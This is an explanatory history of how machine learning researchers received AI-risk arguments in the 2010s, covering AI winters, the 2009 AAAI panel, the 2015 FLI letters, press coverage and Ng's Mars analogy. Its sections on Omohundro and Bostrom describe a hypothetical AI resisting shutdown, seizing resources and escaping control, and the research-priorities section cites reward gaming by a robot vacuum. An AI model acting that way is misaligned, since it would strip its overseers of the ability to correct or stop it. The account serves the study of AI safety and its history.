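# Machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk in the 2010s and the reputational cost of engaging with it

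## Background: machine learning, AI risk and the bad name of general AI before 2014

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In the 2010s a small number of philosophers, forum writers and AI professors argued for it. Many of the best-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that builds systems which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, dismissed it in public. Some researchers who took it seriously say that colleagues mocked them, or that they kept quiet. A subject carries a stigma when people expect that anyone who takes it seriously will be seen as unserious, and a researcher who engages with such a subject may lose standing, jobs, students, papers or funding. How far the risk of such losses kept machine learning experts out of AI safety (research meant to keep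 AI systems from causing serious unintended harm) is an open question. They may also have stayed away because they didn't believe the claim, or because of how the people already working on AI risk approached it.

### The argument and the two groups

The basic argument for AI risk starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. The goal that designers give a system leaves out some of what they care about. With a weak system this matters little, because its owners notice the fault and correct it. A very capable system may find ways of reaching the goal that destroy whatever was left out. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and very hard to reach once somebody has switched the system off. The system therefore has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, even without malice or a will to live. Steve Omohundro,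 a former computer science professor at Illinois, set out this reasoning in a paper on the "basic drives" of AI systems. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because people could no longer count on outwitting it. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

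Most of the people who worked on AI risk, who came to be known as safety researchers, were outside the AI profession. Many of their ideas took shape on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. There, according to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a fairly tight-knit group of futurists that had emerged in the 1990s discussed the "technological singularity", the point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit established in 2000 and long called the Singularity Institute. MIRI created LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place. The academic centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Around 2009, about twenty people with these concerns lived near one another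 in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, and a larger number commented online.

Machine learning, by contrast, was an established academic field with professorships, doctoral students and selective conferences. The largest conference, now called NeurIPS, has met since 1987. Only a minority of the field worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano led its main university laboratories. Corporate laboratories came late, with Hinton moving to Google in 2013 and LeCun to Facebook soon after. Hardly anyone belonged to both groups, but Shane Legg did. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis in Lugano entitled "Machine Super Intelligence", then co-founded DeepMind, a London company whose declared aim was general AI (AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as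 people, also called AGI), and gave an interview on LessWrong in 2011.

### The AI winters

General AI was the field's original ambition, and its founders openly made optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would arrive in 1978. Many other computer scientists were also optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field, reproduced by Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years and another 32% within fifty.

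Forecasts of general AI then became rare. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three published predictions from between 1971 and 1992, and two of them are by the same roboticist. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser warns that people from other circles might have found different predictions. But histories of the field also suggest that few experts after about 1973 considered general AI a medium-term prospect, partly because they had watched earlier promises fail. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

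An "AI winter" is a period when money and interest drain away after promises about AI go unmet. The best documented one followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as a few hundred rules. The historian Thomas Haigh describes it in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The computer maker DEC boasted that expert systems for configuring its machines saved it more than $40 million a year, start-ups multiplied, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded an ambitious programme that included self-driving military vehicles. At a conference panel in 1984, McDermott described a worst case in which the projects fail, companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

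DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff just to maintain its expert systems, and few other firms could afford anything similar. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no sign that established professors left AI in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic", and neural network researchers presented their work as machine learning, because the AI winter had stigmatised the term "artificial intelligence".

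Historians disagree about how many AI winters there were. Several accounts date the first from about 1973, when DARPA cut its AI funding and the Lighthill report led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Haigh says this winter never happened and that AI research grew steadily during the 1970s. Muehlhauser concludes that the 1980s boom was about narrow commercial products and hardly about general AI. If both are right, the field never lost much funding over general AI, at least outside Britain. Researchers remembered embarrassing forecasts and a funding crash after overselling, and they combined these memories into a single rule against making large claims about machine intelligence. Rodney Brooks, later head of MIT's AI laboratory, observed in 1991 that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more".

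### Reactions to talk of general AI in the 2000s

By 2002 AI's founding ambition was so neglected that it needed a new name. Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, wanted to write a book about it, and Legg suggested calling it "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish it from the typical programs of the time, which did only one thing, such as play poker or turn text into speech. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had used the term in 1997, but neither Goertzel nor Legg knew that. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), the host recalled that in the early 2000s the subject was, in Legg's words, "the lunatic fringe".

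Legg told TIME in 2023 that when he interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he would bring up how soon general AI might come and what dangers it might pose to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and said that Hinton and Bengio both "thought I was pretty crazy" for it.

Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collects some written testimony from nearer the time. David McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, complained that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when it would come. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the singularity seriously since 2006. He introduced this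 opinion on his personal website with the words "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Alexander recalled that when anyone mentioned AI risk to the general public around 2007, the usual answer was to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed it.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher who became a prominent sceptic about AI risk, helped to organise a NeurIPS workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s. Ng recalls in the letter *Artificial General Intelligence* that the topic was controversial. Ng says that entrepreneurs and business leaders later produced so much hype that many respectable scientists avoided discussing general AI, much as responsible physicists had once risked their reputations by talking about cold fusion.

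This is decent evidence that general AI had a bad name, but weaker evidence about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio found Legg's date crazy, and Ng's scientists were avoiding a research goal that Ng thought was a good one. The bad name extended to AI risk because nobody can warn about the dangers of general AI without supposing that it is feasible. These witnesses also report no damage to their careers. Legg won a prize for his thesis on superintelligence, and McAllester and Davison held senior posts. But they are the ones who stayed and prospered, and anyone who dropped the subject early would be missing from such a list.

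### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng, Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and McAllester. The panel did not include Hinton, LeCun, Bengio or anyone from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long term. It was therefore partly a reply to outsiders from the start, as Horvitz indicated when he told the press that the profession would sooner or later have to make a statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati".

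After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. One subgroup dealt with near-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, another with law and ethics, and a third, on "pace, concerns, control", with the intelligence explosion and the loss of human control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They also reported a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and judge its likelihood. Yet the third subgroup also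 proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman gave no reasons themselves, except that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel disagreed more than the word "overall" suggests. According to Slate Star Codex, McAllester chaired the subgroup on long-term control. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, reports McAllester saying that machines would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. A Pittsburgh newspaper quoted McAllester calling self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester would hardly have been left in charge of that subgroup if there had been a stigma strong enough to silence people. Selman's later recollection in the slides *Intelligence Explosion*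 suggests a milder reaction, in which the panel felt no great urgency and found the warnings too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped" because they came from outside AI.

The press coverage can only have strengthened that feeling, because a panel of sceptics had met to calm the public and the resulting stories caused alarm instead. In July 2009, before the interim report appeared, the New York Times ran *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) on its front page. The story reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of centralised superintelligence and worried more about crime, jobs and autonomous weapons. It also included Horvitz's comparison of singularity enthusiasts to believers in the Rapture. The headline gave little hint of any of this. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* was more alarmist still, though it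 quoted the investor Chris Dixon, who said his acquaintances in AI research were "embarrassed by the lack of progress, not worried about too much". The blog Computational Complexity commented that the Times story read a bit like bad science fiction.

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) writes that Stanford's standing study of AI's effects grew out of the panel.

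### AlexNet and the standing of deep learning

Neural networks also had a bad reputation, especially within AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s the major AI textbooks had dropped the approach or, in one case, dismissed it in two sentences. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised a way of training networks with more layers, but it needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had. Interest rose briefly in the 1990s, but neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

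In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition for programs that recognise what is in a picture. They ran it on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computation. AlexNet beat every other entry by a wide margin, including programs with specialised algorithms that their makers had refined for years. Other networks won contests in recognising traffic signs and screening molecules for drugs. An investment rush followed, and according to Communications of the ACM it eventually outgrew the expert systems boom.

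Deep learning researchers had just seen their own long-dismissed idea succeed, but on the whole they were not receptive to the idea of AI risk. Nobody surveyed them about their reasons at the time, but their history suggests some. They had succeeded through measured results on narrow tasks, after decades in which grand talk about thinking machines had only harmed AI. They also knew how little AlexNet could do besides classify images. With money pouring in again, another round of inflated expectations seemed the most likely cause of a new AI winter, which is why LeCun, for one, complained so often about hype. The warnings about AI risk also came from people who had played no part in deep learning's success, and MIRI's own research was mathematical and made little use of neural networks.

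But the same results moved some AI researchers the other way. About five years after the panel, Selman said that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of researchers, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million in early 2014, and DeepMind's founders made setting up an AI ethics board at Google one of their conditions.

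## How the field received Superintelligence and the open letters of 2015

Between April 2014 and January 2016, the argument about AI risk became public, and the press presented it as one between celebrities and the people who build AI.

### The article of April 2014

In April 2014, to coincide with the release of Transcendence, a film with Johnny Depp as a rogue AI, the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever". Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, they wrote, AI might later bring both wealth and upheaval to the economy,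 and further ahead machines might redesign themselves until nobody could control them. They argued that humanity would not simply wait if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet it was more or less doing that with AI. They complained that few people did serious research on the problem outside four nonprofits, one of which, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegmark had just co-founded.

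The press soon treated the article as Hawking's. In May it reappeared in The Independent as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Other outlets rewrote it as news, including TheBlaze in *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) and TechRadar in *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which had good reason to advertise an AI professor's support, credited the warning to Hawking alone. Russell, the only author whom machine learning researchers could not dismiss as an outsider, was missing from the headlines.

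### *Superintelligence* and the demon

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which was considering whether donors should fund work on AI risk, quoted its central argument at length in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Bostrom argued that a machine that reached human-level intelligence might quickly go far beyond it. He thought a fast or medium transition more likely than a slow one. The first superintelligence might therefore gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it.

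Bostrom's second claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He argued that we therefore shouldn't assume a superintelligence will be benevolent or wise, and that it is technically much easier to build one that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He also adopted Omohundro's point about resources and resistance to shutdown, which he called "instrumental convergence". People could threaten the machine's plans, and they are made of "conveniently located atoms". Bostrom concluded that humanity could easily become extinct soon after such a machine appeared. In one of his examples, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell stressed that the trouble in such cases is that the machine pursues the flawed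 goal people gave it, not that it misunderstands what they want.

GiveWell listed some possible objections to this argument. Before engineers build agents that act in the world, they might build very capable tools that only answer questions, which would change the circumstances in which people had to deal with agents. A machine with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward signal and do nothing else. Progress past human level might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

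Edge.org held a discussion of *Superintelligence* under the title "The Myth of AI", and GiveWell considered the discussion broadly representative of the case against AI risk. Russell complained there that many contributors were answering bad arguments, about machines that become conscious and turn evil, and ignoring the better ones by Omohundro and Bostrom. He put the better argument in mathematical terms. Suppose a system can change n things, but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. The system will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. If people care about one of those, the solution that scores best on the objective may be terrible for them.

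Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did much to popularise a picture of AI that differed from Bostrom's. At an MIT aerospace symposium in October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and favoured some regulatory oversight, as reported in ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*. People mostly remembered his line "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", which The Week's *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans* printed beside Eric Horvitz's reply that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control. A demon is malicious and has a will of its own, and Bostrom's argument requires neither. In December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could "spell the end of the human race". An AI expert answered in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that Hawking was "simultaneously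 wrong and right" and that people would never be "silicon slaves", although Bostrom's paperclip example doesn't involve slavery.

Some of the blame lies with the people who raised the alarm. Hawking and his co-authors chose to introduce the subject through a Hollywood film, and Musk chose the demon metaphor himself. A Slate writer quoted by Slate Star Codex reported that computer scientists found Musk's musings "not completely crazy" but thought that talk of demons might hinder the sober collaboration Musk said he wanted.

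### The letter of January 2015

From 2 to 4 January 2015, FLI brought about 70 researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it invited no reporters and did not publish a full list of attendees because it wanted people to speak candidly. On 11 January, FLI released an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported over 70 signatories on the first day.

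The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mostly cheerful. It begins with the field's recent successes in speech recognition, translation and driverless cars. It recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and the nearest thing to a warning is a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls". One passage, on how everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, is almost word for word the same as in the Hawking article. *Research Priorities* omits the remark that the passage leads up to in that article, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

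AI risk entered through an attachment, a longer document on research priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published a version of it in AAAI's magazine. The first half deals with short-term matters such as unemployment, the liability of driverless cars, privacy and software that works as intended. They divide the technical work under four headings:

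- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to collect as much dirt as possible can dump its container and clean up the same dirt again and again.
- Security means protecting the system from manipulation by outsiders.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

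The second half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applies the same headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It argues that if there is a "non-negligible probability" that such systems will arrive in the foreseeable future, some research on them is justified now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It adds that few researchers would claim with great confidence that the probability is negligible, and cites Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. Its proposals include work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down or alter them. It ends with the intelligence explosion and quotes the AAAI panel's overall scepticism about it.

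People can accept the insurance argument without agreeing much about probabilities, which helps explain how so many could accept the document. But the argument depends on research being useful when done so early. A sceptic could grant a small probability and still doubt that anyone in 2015 knew enough about future systems to make them safer. GiveWell conceded that later researchers, who would understand the dangers better, might make the early work redundant.

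Almost all the leading figures in deep learning signed the FLI letter. AAAI's magazine printed the names of the earliest signatories. The first fifteen include LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of DeepMind, and four people who had sat on the AAAI panel (Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni). Ilya Sutskever, Tom Mitchell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking appear further down. Ng is not on FLI's list of prominent signatories. By the winter the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures.

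### What a signature showed

The signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, a claim that a researcher who cared only about driverless cars could sincerely accept. Signing did not commit them to give money or change their own research, and they gave no opinion on how likely a catastrophe was.

Selman, who signed the letter and contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that it was meant partly to calm the hysteria journalists were spreading, and to raise near-term concerns. He said superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought it was a job for "a few people", who might try to define the problem the way theoretical physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost exclusively with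 superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

The headlines she had in mind probably included the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* and CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Nobody had made the pledge the BBC described. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* summed up the proposal as an attempt to avoid "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse". The BBC's article was more accurate than its headline and covered unemployment and infrastructure failure, but it returned to Hawking's December interview. A researcher who had signed a mild letter about robust software could see it reported the next day as a warning of doom.

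Journalists had some basis for connecting the letter with superintelligence. At the time, FLI described its current focus as the risks of human-level AI. On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for FLI to distribute as research grants, and talked of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. Popular Science, which had just scolded other journalists for reading superintelligence into the letter, added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

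In August 2015, GiveWell was unsure how far the signatories meant to support research on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. If they did, GiveWell saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, signing without any public disclaimer suggested "a general lack of engagement with this question". This also concerned GiveWell, because the people best placed to examine the danger might not be examining it.

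The second half of this reading is right that a signature is poor evidence of belief, but GiveWell's two possibilities leave out Selman's position. He had thought about superintelligence, publicly called it a minor worry, and signed because a little research seemed sensible. LeCun similarly told an interviewer that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". These were informed judgments that the problem deserved low priority, and they count somewhat against the case for AI risk, whereas neither of GiveWell's explanations for the signatures could.

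The letter shows that by January 2015 a leading machine learning researcher could sign alongside Yudkowsky without visible embarrassment, at least when the text left out Yudkowsky's main claim. Any stigma applied to that stronger claim, or to the way some people argued for it, not to AI safety as a whole.

### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

At the end of January Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Popular Science replied within days with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer, Erik Sofge, questioned LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the start-up Vicarious. He said he had chosen them for their experience with machine learning, not their opinions. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers",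 people who struggle to make systems work at all, "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

All four had signed the FLI letter a few weeks earlier. The article's evidence was also milder than its verdict. LeCun thought that Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons was exaggerated "but also misinterpreted", Bengio ruled nothing out for the distant future, and Sofge conceded that the difference between panic and caution was a matter of degree. But signing the letter evidently did not mean doing the safety research it supported. Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, although Musk had invested in the company to monitor AI.

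More articles of this kind followed in the spring, including Sherman's (2015) *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* in Fortune. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in the field worried instead about "the fear-mongering", which might turn away investors and students or lead somebody who believed the claims to attack researchers. Fusion ran *The Case Against Killer Robots From A Guy Actually Building AI*, in which readers could "practically hear" Ng facepalming at Musk and Hawking.

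This public mockery was usually aimed at famous people from outside the field. A doctoral student in machine learning who privately shared Gates's concern would have gathered from such articles that real researchers did not. Stigma can spread this way, but a journalist wrote the phrase about genuine researchers, and these articles contain no example of a machine learning researcher ridiculing a colleague.

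### The lists of Naam and Alexander

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates had never worked on AI and asked what AI researchers thought. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted four of them, Etzioni, LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University. Etzioni objected that intelligence does not entail free will. Littman called it unrealistic to fear "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us", though he took near-term failures such as crashes caused by trading algorithms seriously. Ng said that few people he talked to thought the field was on a path to consciousness. Naam added that nobody would want to buy a car with opinions of its own. Most of these objections address the fear of a machine that becomes conscious or chooses its own goals, but not Bostrom's paperclip factory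 example, in which the machine does neither.

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex replied with a counter-list of ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It includes Legg, McAllester, Davison, Omohundro, Russell, Schmidhuber, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton had told the Puerto Rico conference that AIs "will not be under our control". Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable when asked about them on Reddit. Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, public statements understated the concern, but he was trying to persuade these people and gave no names or numbers.

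Neither list could show what the field thought. Naam didn't explain how he chose his four researchers. Alexander included only people who had made several strong statements in favour of a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk from superintelligence, so everyone on his list held at least one of those views. Some were not warning of any danger. Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and FLI for help and suggestions with the post. Neither writer said how many researchers they had considered and left out.

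Alexander's list was still enough to refute articles claiming that real AI researchers did not worry, because a few eminent counterexamples disprove a claim about everybody. Naam's list likewise refuted the idea that informed people all agreed with Bostrom. A writer at EconLib compared such rival lists to those on the minimum wage, where experts line up on both sides because economists do not know who is right, and found the possibility that the same was true of AI very worrying. The lists alone cannot show whether it was, since anyone can list eminent people who hold a view shared by only 5% of a large profession. Only a survey of researchers chosen without regard to their opinions could have shown what proportion held each view.

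Alexander didn't think the two camps were far apart. In his account, both sceptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans on research. FLI endorsed this account two days later in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015). LeCun's and Horvitz's fuller statements fit the description. But "a few bright people" can mean a small theoretical sideline, as it did for Selman, or the start of a major field, as it did for Russell, who expected control to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion. Alexander acknowledged serious disagreement about urgency. He traced it to whether AI might advance so suddenly that researchers would need to do the work beforehand, and he saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions on the issue understood that possibility.

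### The weapons letter and the Luddite award

In late July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Musk, Hawking and Noam Chomsky, according to The Conversation's *Open letter*. The letter addressed a different danger from AI risk, which concerns machines that escape human control whatever their owners intend. An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its owner wants and still make the world worse, for instance because governments go to war more readily when they risk none of their own soldiers. Such weapons also needed no general AI. The January documents had taken no side on a ban, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had only asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and enforce it.

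A signature on the July letter was therefore no evidence that the signer believed in AI risk, but it was easy to read that way. The same institute had published both the January and July letters, and the same celebrities had signed them. WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the January text as "a similar letter" with similar concerns. "Killer robots" was the established nickname for autonomous weapons, and Fusion had already used it for superintelligence in the headline about Ng. The warnings had not clearly separated the two subjects either, since the Hawking article of 2014 went from weapons to runaway machines within a paragraph or two.

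Journalists were still confusing warnings about AI risk with the campaign against killer robots in December 2015. On 21 December, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, given for the year's worst obstruction of technology. ITIF (2015) listed "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse and campaigners against killer robots as separate nominees. But Raw Story, in the headline of *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), gave Musk's offence as "comparing artificial intelligence to killer robots". Gizmodo Australia objected to the nomination, which it traced to the January letter, and described that letter as a warning that AI might become "an apocalyptic threat".

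ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won the award with 27% of a public vote, but did not give the number of voters. It described the winners as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who stirred fear and hysteria". ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named only Musk and Hawking as members, adding that "of course" neither was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, again merged the two entries, telling readers of The Independent that the pair had won for their warnings about AI and "killer robots".

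The award is weak evidence about machine learning researchers, because a policy think tank chose the nominees and anonymous members of the public picked the winner. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published on a blog of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, opposed the award and called the whole exercise "dumb". But many researchers shared Atkinson's reason for giving it. He feared that doomsday scenarios would frighten policymakers and erode support for AI research, much as Bengio feared losing investors and students.

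## The arguments machine learning leaders gave for dismissing the risk

Leading machine learning researchers gave other reasons for playing down AI risk besides fear for the field's funding. They argued that general AI was too distant to work on, that nobody knew how to build it, that a machine would have no wish to rule anyone, that the subject drew attention away from present harms, and that the people raising the alarm didn't know the technology. Some of these arguments, if correct, make a catastrophe unlikely, while others would hold even if a catastrophe were likely, because they concern how researchers should spend their time or what they should say in public.

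### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that AI risk is too far off to work on. A reporter from Fusion interviewed him in February 2015 for *The case against killer robots*, an article now published under the name Splinter. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overcrowding and pollution might kill people there after centuries of settlement, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know "how to productively work on that".

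Ng repeated the comparison for years in different wording. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In March 2016, just after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion, Ng made the same comparison about "killer robots" at a San Francisco conference, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. A year later Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, quoted him on "evil AI killer robots".

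The first version compares two kinds of work and gives a reason, that work done so early would achieve nothing. The later versions compare two kinds of worry and omit that reason. They are weaker arguments, because people can sensibly worry about a problem they don't yet know how to work on. A commenter on OphilaDros's LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") pointed out that Ng's real objection was that he saw no fruitful open problem, and that the usual disputes about dates and machine goals did not address it.

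Stuart Russell gave the best reply in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until year 49 to start work. Russell also corrected the Mars analogy, arguing that the field was trying to build general AI and so resembled people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had already made the point about timing in its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He and Bostrom expected general AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did, but they wanted work to begin anyway because they thought safety would need "several decades of careful preparation".

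An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that making general AI safe takes 20 years of research, and that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years. For simplicity, suppose also that if it does arrive in that period, it arrives in year 25. Researchers who start now finish in year 20, with five years to spare. If they wait ten years, they finish in year 30, with a 10% chance that general AI arrives five years before they are ready. If they wait for an unmistakable sign, and it comes five years before general AI, they will have done only a quarter of the work when general AI arrives. A delay of up to five years adds no risk, but any longer delay carries the full 10% risk.

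The result is less dramatic if the 10% is spread evenly over the 25 years, at 0.4 percentage points a year. Even research that starts now then comes too late for 8 of the 10 points, because in those cases the machine arrives during the first 20 years. Starting now covers the other 2 points, but each year of delay loses 0.4 of them, so none are left after five years. The added risk of catastrophe also depends on how often an unprepared world would suffer one. If the chance is one in ten, a five-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points when arrival dates are spread evenly, and a ten-year delay adds a full point when arrival comes at the end of the 25 years. These increases are small, but the catastrophe might be extinction, and avoiding them would take only a modest research programme.

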